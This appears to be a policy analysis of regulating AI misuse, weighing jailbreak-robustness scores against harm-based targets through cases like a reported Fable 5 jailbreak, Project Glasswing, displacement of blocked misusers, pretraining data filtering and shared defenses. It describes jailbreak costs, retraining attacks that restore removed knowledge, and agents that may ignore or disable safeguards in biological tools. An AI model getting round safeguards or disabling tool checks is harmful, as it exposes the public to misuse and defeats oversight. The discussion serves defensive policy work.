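Under a harm test, officials would first have asked what an attacker could do with a jailbroken Fable 5 that they couldn't do with GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, a comparison Anthropic made afterward. They would also have asked how many people knew the technique and how soon Anthropic would notice someone using it. Anthropic had started keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks.

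They would also have had to count the harm done by withdrawing the model. Companies and agencies were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that the order affected the National Security Agency, among others. An interagency review might have raised this, but a Commerce Department official told Congress that none had taken place and none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

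If Anthropic's comparison is right, the jailbreak added almost no uplift, and a harm test would not have justified the withdrawal. A harm test might well have justified it if the officials were right that the jailbreak gave access to the model's full abilities. But a restriction based on nationality would then have been too narrow, because an American criminal could have used the same technique.

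The June order's use of nationality makes more sense if officials mainly feared foreign governments. A couple of weeks earlier, officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that an organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to that worry. The government may therefore have been partly concerned about who was using the models, which a better classifier would not resolve.

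A working identity check would have done more to limit the withdrawal than to reduce the risk. If Anthropic had known its users' nationalities, it could have kept serving Americans while it worked on the classifier. But Greenberg Traurig points out that companies build these models into their internal software, where a foreign employee can use them through the employer's account. Anthropic would have needed every such customer to check its own staff.

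Even a perfect nationality check would not have made Fable 5 harder to jailbreak or kept out Americans with bad intentions. It would mainly have helped by giving officials an option between leaving the model open and closing it to everyone. They found such an option for Mythos 5 two weeks later, when they let around 100 selected organizations use it again. A developer that already had strong identity checks could have offered something similar for Fable 5 on the first evening.

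### The looser biology safeguards

Anthropic treated biology even more cautiously than cybersecurity. When it launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a more precise classifier, which reduced these handovers by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5.

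Anthropic accepted the early false positives so that it could release the model weeks or months sooner. A robustness target that ignored false positives would encourage developers to make the same choice, but would not encourage them to narrow the classifier afterward. Narrowing it took expert advice, new training data and retraining, none of which lowers an attack success rate.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in June and July, but the service then still blocked nearly everything to do with biology, so the result may not hold after the change. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous and dual-use research questions, but gives no error rate. If FAR.AI repeated its test on the new version, a lower score would mean the broader blocking had been stopping some attacks, and an unchanged score would mean most of the original blocking had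 protected nobody.

### Where blocked misusers go

A stronger safeguard prevents little harm if the people it stops can get similar help elsewhere. Let *s* be the share of blocked misusers who switch to another model, and *q* the harm they can do with it, as a fraction of what they could have done with the first. If the rest give up, then

**share of harm prevented = 1 − s × q**

The same improvement in a robustness score could correspond to very different reductions in harm, depending on how many blocked users switch to another model and how useful that model is to them. In an invented example, if 95% of blocked fraudsters switch to a model that is 95% as useful to them, blocking them prevents about 10% of the harm. If half of the blocked people who want to make a biological weapon switch to a model that is only 20% as useful to them, blocking them prevents 90% of the harm.

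*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case in which someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same person later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models, many of them Chinese, running on the group's own computers. The refusal would count as a success on a prompt test, but it apparently didn't stop the campaign.

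The case can't establish how often people switch, because a group with hundreds of staff has more alternatives than most misusers. But it isn't an isolated case. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the groups the company banned increasingly appeared to use several AI models. British officials found in November 2026 that attackers were using cheap open models and resold access to commercial ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that skilled attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid a developer's monitoring. If so, developers' reports understate switching, because they describe only the people who stayed.

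Misusers can also move between models from the same developer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including Russian espionage, data theft and fraud. The people involved used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one group, which was copying a model's abilities, used Fable or Mythos.

One would expect this if Fable 5's stronger safeguards worked. But the public could use Fable 5 for only about two of those nine months. Fable is also more capable than most criminals need, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects. Whatever kept misusers away from Fable, they still did serious damage with models that had weaker safeguards. A regulator who tested only a company's newest model would have missed that damage.

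Displacement matters more when the alternatives are close behind. The open letter's signatories say the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones. Isaac Harris, who runs a nonprofit concerned with AI and national security, told Thomas and colleagues that it was still unclear how the administration would handle Chinese models with equally dangerous abilities and fewer safeguards. A robustness target for American developers can delay the public's access to a new ability, but raising their models' scores prevents much less misuse once an open model has that ability.

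### Misuse that needs no jailbreak

Dating scams, like phishing, can rely on ordinary requests. OpenAI banned a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. It was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate messages between Chinese-speaking managers and Indonesian-speaking staff, and analyze their accounts.

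In another case, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money that people had lost to earlier scams. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from victims. They also had it produce fake bar association membership cards. A stricter model might have refused to make the cards, but developers can't reasonably make a model refuse to translate polite letters from lawyers.

OpenAI found that what these operations got from AI didn't determine how well they did. Some AI-written posts reached tens of thousands of people, while others from the same batch reached almost nobody. The popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more. In the dating scam, targeted advertising appears to have been important. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that most defenses against such misuse belong outside the model.

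Harm can also come from combining answers that each look harmless, and a test that scores answers one at a time doesn't measure that harm.

The effect of jailbreak resistance on hacking is less clear. Mishcon de Reya reports that 67.3% of the 832 banned accounts in an Anthropic study had used AI to write malicious software. Stronger safeguards should have more effect here than on fraud, because malicious software is easier to recognize than a scammer's love letter. The figure probably overstates that effect, since accounts with openly malicious requests are the easiest to find and ban. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September report had Claude rebuild its malicious software whenever security products detected it. A model that reliably refused to do this would at least have forced the group to use something else.

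### Who gives up when a model refuses

The best argument that robustness reduces harm is that it hinders people with little skill or money. In FAR.AI's tests, the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak ranged from $58 to more than $14,000, depending on the model. That difference wouldn't matter to a spy agency, but it would to a lone person with a few thousand dollars, who probably also wouldn't know how to begin the search. Anthropic likewise says that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks of Fable 5 costly and laborious, although it is judging its own product.

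People who depend on a model for skills they lack matter more as models improve. Anthropic reports that individuals, including one political hacker with stolen access keys, have used AI to run campaigns that would have required several skilled operators a year earlier. A refusal hinders these people more than it hinders an expert, who can do the missing step by hand. A beginner may also waste months on a wrong or incomplete answer that an expert could recognize.

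This matters most for attacks that could kill thousands of people. Governments that want biological weapons can employ scientists, and US intelligence agencies think several states probably still have bioweapons programs. A model might speed their work, but it would give far more help to someone who couldn't otherwise start. If most of a model's uplift goes to beginners, and safeguards mainly stop beginners, better safeguards remove most of the uplift. Anthropic also judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor biological capabilities that they couldn't find anywhere else, so a beginner blocked by its safeguards would have no equally useful alternative.

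According to WDBO, the September report includes a case in which someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. But nobody can count the people who gave up after a refusal, so the argument about beginners relies on reasoning about skill and effort, with little data.

Resistance to jailbreaks also protects less once a skilled person publishes a jailbreak, because beginners can then use it without having to find their own until the developer fixes it. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* similarly argues that, for Fable 5, the severity of a breach and the speed of the response matter more than whether a breach is possible. Anthropic has since opened a channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks and promised to monitor its most important reporting channels around the clock.

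Making one model more resistant to jailbreaks may also fail to lower misuse because, as FAR.AI argues, an attacker needs only the least protected capable model within reach. Gemini 4 Neon's biological safeguards did worse than GPT-6.2 Astra's in Gray Swan's November tests, so raising GPT-6.2 Astra's score would do little to stop someone willing to try both models.

### Where the score is a good guide to harm

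Resistance to jailbreaks is a good proxy for lower misuse when the request itself reveals the danger, when the misuser lacks the skill to cause the harm without the model's answer, and when no other model is nearly as useful. These conditions are met most fully for biological weapons and least fully for fraud.

| Harm | Does the request reveal its purpose? | Can a blocked misuser get similar help elsewhere? | What a better score implies |
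|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack by a beginner | Often | Only from a few highly capable models | Probably much less risk, if all those models improve |
| Biological weapons program run by a state | Sometimes, but experts can present it as research | Yes, from its own scientists | Some delay |
| Hacking with abilities only the newest models have | Sometimes | Not until open-weight models catch up | Less harm for some months |
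| Routine hacking | Sometimes | Yes | Slightly higher costs for attackers |
| Fraud and propaganda | Rarely | Yes | Very little |

The reported jailbreak of Fable 5 gave access to routine hacking abilities if Anthropic's tests are right, and to the newest abilities if the officials were right. The attack success rate is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires running the same task on the other models an attacker could use. Anthropic and its partners did this in less than three weeks, and a regulator could require it before acting on a reported jailbreak.

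## Withheld capabilities and the defenses neither target rewards

A developer can prevent nearly all misuse of a model by letting nobody use it. A harm target that counts only harm gives this the best possible score, even if the model could have helped people cure diseases or repair software. A robustness target is closer to neutral, because testers normally can't score a model they can't access.

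Developers usually choose something less extreme. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both gave vetted organizations capabilities that they withheld from the public.

### What defenders gained from restricted models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners in this program, Project Glasswing, maintain software that much of the internet depends on. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update after the first month, explained that no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their software before attackers got a similar model.

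The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in that month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were high or critical. By May 22 Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 such flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75, or 14%.

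In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

His complaint about patching is fair for open-source projects, though less so for partners like Mozilla. Anthropic replies that most of its reports were recent, and that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. It also concedes that maintainers are overloaded and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. That supports Anthropic's view that the model was unusually dangerous, but doesn't show whether other models could have found the same flaws.

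Defenders outside the program had to work without the model. In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If 200,000 needed them, the first 200 partners made up one in 1,000 of that group. This ratio overstates the loss in protection, because a partner's repairs also protect everyone who uses its software. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

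The head start was also temporary. Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. Once they do, keeping Mythos from the public will prevent much less harm, because people can misuse those models instead, but defenders without access will still lose its benefits. A harm target that counted only misuse of Anthropic's own models would still reward the restriction.

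In April, OpenAI argued against confining such models to a few partners, since attackers would use whatever tools they could get (OpenAI, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, 2026). But in November, it initially limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to a small number of approved customers because of concerns about cyberattacks, according to Shao (*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, 2026). In practice, the two companies disagree less than OpenAI's April argument suggested.

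OpenAI also restricted GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research. It opened the model to qualified American businesses in April 2026 and to eligible organizations worldwide in September. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved staff (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

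The approved organizations got a better tool for some work. In a test with the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, the best of GPT-Rosalind's ten attempts beat more than 95% of human experts' scores at predicting the function of RNA sequences. Scientists without access lost some help, but far from all of it, because they could still use GPT-5.4, which GPT-Rosalind beat on only 6 of 11 tasks in a benchmark of laboratory research skills. These tests don't measure how much misuse the restriction prevented.

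### How counting benefits changes the choice

The effect of leaving out benefits is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a developer can release a model in four ways, with these invented results in millions of dollars a year:

| Who can use the model | Harm from misuse | Harm that defenders prevent | Other benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 vetted organizations | 5 | 60 | 20 |
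| The public, with safeguards | 40 | 80 | 300 |
| The public, without safeguards | 600 | 100 | 400 |

A regulator who counts only harm from misuse will prefer that nobody use the model. If the regulator also counts the harm that defenders prevent, the vetted release is best, because it reduces harm by $55 million overall, compared with $40 million for the public release with safeguards. If the regulator counts other benefits too, such as new drugs, the public release with safeguards is best, because it is worth $340 million, compared with $75 million for the vetted release. The release without safeguards comes last under all three methods.

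A target for total harm would count some of the missing benefits, such as fewer attacks on hospitals that repair their software, but not the new drugs.

How much this matters depends on how the regulator enforces the target. A developer that is already below a fixed limit gains nothing by withholding more. A $50 million limit on harm from misuse would let the developer release the model to the public with safeguards. A $10 million limit would force it to offer the model only to vetted organizations, and society would lose $265 million in net benefits.

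If the developer instead pays for all the harm, its choice depends on how much of the benefit it can turn into revenue. Suppose it earns a quarter of the "other benefits" and nothing from the attacks that defenders prevent. The public release with safeguards then earns $75 million and costs $40 million in penalties, so the developer goes ahead. If it earns only a tenth, the public release earns $30 million against the same penalties, and the vetted release earns $2 million and costs $5 million. Both lose money, so the developer would withhold the model from everyone, although either release would have been better for society.

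A regulator could add benefits to the target, but the developer would then have a reason to exaggerate them, just as it has a reason to understate harm. A more modest correction would require any developer that restricts a model to explain how defenders can apply for access, and to review the restriction when competitors release similar models.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can also withhold one subject instead of a whole model, for example by removing documents about dangerous biology from the training data. The public can still use the model for other things.

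In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion *parameters*, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. They filtered the training data in up to two stages. The first stage flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms and approved the rest, more than 90% of the total, without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier selected which flagged documents to remove, using less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, more than 8% of the total.

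The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could do well on the original test without knowing the biology, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder version in which the model couldn't compare the choices, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtering caused no observed loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

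Filtering was especially useful against people who retrain a model to restore capabilities its developer suppressed. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of relevant text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, earlier safeguards consistently fail within several hundred steps.

Filtering training data is one of the few defenses that still work after a developer releases a model's *weights*, the learned numbers needed to run it. Bans and classifiers don't prevent misuse of downloaded copies, and a little retraining can undo refusal training. If the model never learned the dangerous material, a misuser has to find it and teach it to the model, which many beginners couldn't do.

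A robustness target would reward this durability only if testers tried retraining the model as well as prompting it. A harm target would reward it if the forecast included people who download the model.

The experiment tested this resistance with retraining attacks that each took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, but a well-funded group could continue for much longer. No defense in the experiment withstood the strongest combination of attacks. The test questions measured factual knowledge, not whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

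Filtered models still answered well when the researchers gave them the summary of a scientific paper containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model offers little uplift in such cases, because a person who can search for the paper doesn't need the model to find it. This argument is less reassuring when the person is a beginner who can find the paper but can't understand it.

Results from small models may not apply to the larger ones that companies sell. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced knowledge of the removed subject more in larger models. That is encouraging, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and a far more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the remaining data.

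Developers of biological models already filter training data. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Researchers later improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities by retraining it on genomes its developers had left out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents may increasingly help people restore such abilities. If so, filtering will protect less against beginners, who currently lack the skills to do this.

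Filtering also takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could let trusted users connect a filtered model to a database of the removed material. This would work only while the developer controlled access to the model. Filtering would probably help less with hacking, because finding software flaws draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, which a developer could hardly remove.

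### Why no developer gets paid for shared defenses

Withholding and filtering lose much of their value once someone else offers the same capability, and the cost of doing so can fall quickly. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note that the computing to train GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They therefore urge governments and companies to invest in *adaptation*, or reducing the harm from a capability without limiting who has it.

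Adaptation can work at three points. Against phishing, a company can make it harder for criminals to find its employees' contact details, which may prevent the attempt. It can train employees to recognize fake messages, so fewer attempts succeed. And it can keep some false documents on its servers, which makes stolen files less useful.

Measures such as DNA screening often reduce harm whichever model the criminal used, which makes them hard to fund. Suppose DNA screening costs $10 million a year and prevents $50 million in expected harm, spread evenly across misuse of ten developers' models. If a harm target counted only the harm from each developer's own model, the screening would save each developer $5 million in expected penalties. None would pay $10 million for that, although the benefit to society is five times the cost. Under a robustness target, the screening would not reduce any developer's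 penalties.

Warnings to competitors have the same problem. When a developer bans a criminal, it could tell other companies whom to look for. The warning takes staff time, may reveal that the developer's own safeguards failed, and mostly prevents harm on competitors' services. A developer whose target covers only its own share of harm has no reason to send it. The same is true of warnings about a new jailbreak that also works on other models.

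In its April plan, OpenAI acknowledged that misusers already work across several models and accounts, and that no single laboratory sees everything. It called for faster sharing of abuse patterns through the Frontier Model Forum or a similar body. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to provide its threat reports before publication. Competitors would benefit from these promises only if officials passed the information on.

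Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, points out that companies and governments already have some structures for sharing information about cyberattacks but no ready-made equivalent for biological threats. Much of what governments know about those threats is also classified. She argues for a center where government and industry could share this information before a crisis.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly bans a security researcher and its competitors act on the warning, the researcher may lose access to every major model. A sharing system would need a way to appeal bans and correct errors.

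Fast repair brings the developer more direct benefits, but neither target reliably rewards it. A single prompt test can't measure repair speed, and a developer can promise fast repairs in a forecast without spending anything on them until something goes wrong. Penalties reward fast repair only to the extent that investigators can trace the harm. If a jailbreak caused $1 million of harm a day and investigators traced one case in ten, repairing it in 2 days instead of 20 would prevent $18 million of harm but save the developer only $1.8 million in penalties.

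Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary defenses against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Keeping this promise requires staff to be available at all hours, even on the many days when nothing happens.

Help for defenders also mostly benefits people outside the company, but developers have paid for some of it voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a commitment to organizations that protect essential systems, which Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) put at $1 billion in subsidized access to models, training, technical support and partnerships. Eligible organizations include local governments, water systems and regional banks. Developers can have commercial reasons for such programs, since a utility that learns to use a developer's model may later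 become a paying customer.

Cheap access to a model will help less if nobody has time to repair the flaws it finds. In three weeks, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source projects took two weeks to patch on average. Another engineer may help open-source maintainers more than another scanning tool would.

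DNA screening has become more important as AI agents learn to use biological tools. The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside individual tools aren't enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them. In recent tests, improved screening software detected some dangerous sequences that AI had altered, but the software needs continual updates as design methods improve.

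### Would a target for total harm reward them?

A regulator could try to solve the funding problem by charging every developer for the total harm from AI misuse. In the screening example, each developer would then save the full $50 million, so any one of them would be willing to pay the $10 million.

Charging each developer for all the harm from misuse creates the right incentive, but the bills would be enormous. If misuse caused $10 billion of harm a year, ten developers would pay $100 billion between them. Splitting the $10 billion equally would make the total reasonable, but each developer would again save only $5 million from screening, so none would pay for it alone.

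The regulator could instead charge developers only when total harm exceeded an expected level, and pay them when it fell below. Their average bill could then be zero. But suppose total harm normally rises or falls by $2 billion from year to year because of wars, police work or new open-weight models. A developer that reduced harm by $100 million, one-twentieth of that variation, could still owe $2 billion. Some companies would go bankrupt or leave the country, and developers outside the regulator's reach would pay nothing.

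A total-harm limit based on forecasts would avoid this random variation, but each developer could count protections that others had paid for. If governments made DNA screening universal, every developer's forecast would improve even if the developers had spent nothing on it. The regulator could credit only what a developer had added, such as flaws it had helped repair, but a poor choice of what to count could do damage. Open-source maintainers already receive many low-quality reports written by AI, and rewarding each reported flaw would produce more of them. Rewarding each verified repair would be better, although developers would still tend to choose the easiest flaws.

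A target for total harm would therefore punish developers mostly for events they don't control. The estimate of total harm could still help a government decide which shared defenses to require or fund.

### Direct duties and public money

Governments can require someone to provide a shared defense, pay for it, or do both. The table gives examples for each defense.

| Defense | A duty could require | Public money could pay for |
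|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Developers to report serious misuse and jailbreaks | A center that checks reports and passes them on |
| Fast repair | Developers to meet deadlines for severe jailbreaks | Independent tests of each repair |
| Early help for defenders | Developers to offer vetted defenders early access | Staff and training for hospitals and utilities |
| Patched software | Companies to repair products they sell | People who maintain open-source code |
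| DNA screening | Suppliers to screen orders and keep records | Better screening software |

Duties work best when one party already has the information or controls the system. Only the developer knows which accounts it has banned, so a government can't buy that information from anyone else. A duty also protects careful companies from being undercut. A DNA supplier that screens orders bears a cost that its competitors can avoid unless the law requires them all to screen. The Frontier Model Forum cites a June 2026 open letter from supporters of mandatory screening and record-keeping.

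A duty can also lead to hurried or minimal work. A developer facing a strict repair deadline might block a whole category of requests, including many harmless ones. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 had this side effect even after 18 days of work. A developer could also meet a reporting duty with warnings too vague to use.

Public money is more suitable than legal requirements when the people who need to act have no spare staff. A law can't make volunteers repair software faster, and a fine would leave a small water utility with even less money for security. In August 2026, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter supported by more than 150 organizations, asked governments to fund cyber defense, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends making patches open source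 when many organizations can use them, so that one repair can protect all those organizations.

OpenAI proposed more duties in October. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can use advanced AI before attackers have equally powerful tools. The company wants governments to require developers, model hosting services, companies that build products on the models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also wants governments to address underfunded maintenance. These proposals cover several defenses that neither target rewards. They would also bring OpenAI more customers and spread responsibility beyond developers, so a government should compare the cost of OpenAI's tools with that of hiring more engineers.

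Taxpayers don't have to bear the whole cost of public funding. A levy of $1 million on each of the ten developers in the earlier example would pay for the $10 million of DNA screening that none of them would buy alone. A foreign developer of open-weight models might escape the levy, but the screening would still help stop people who misused its models.
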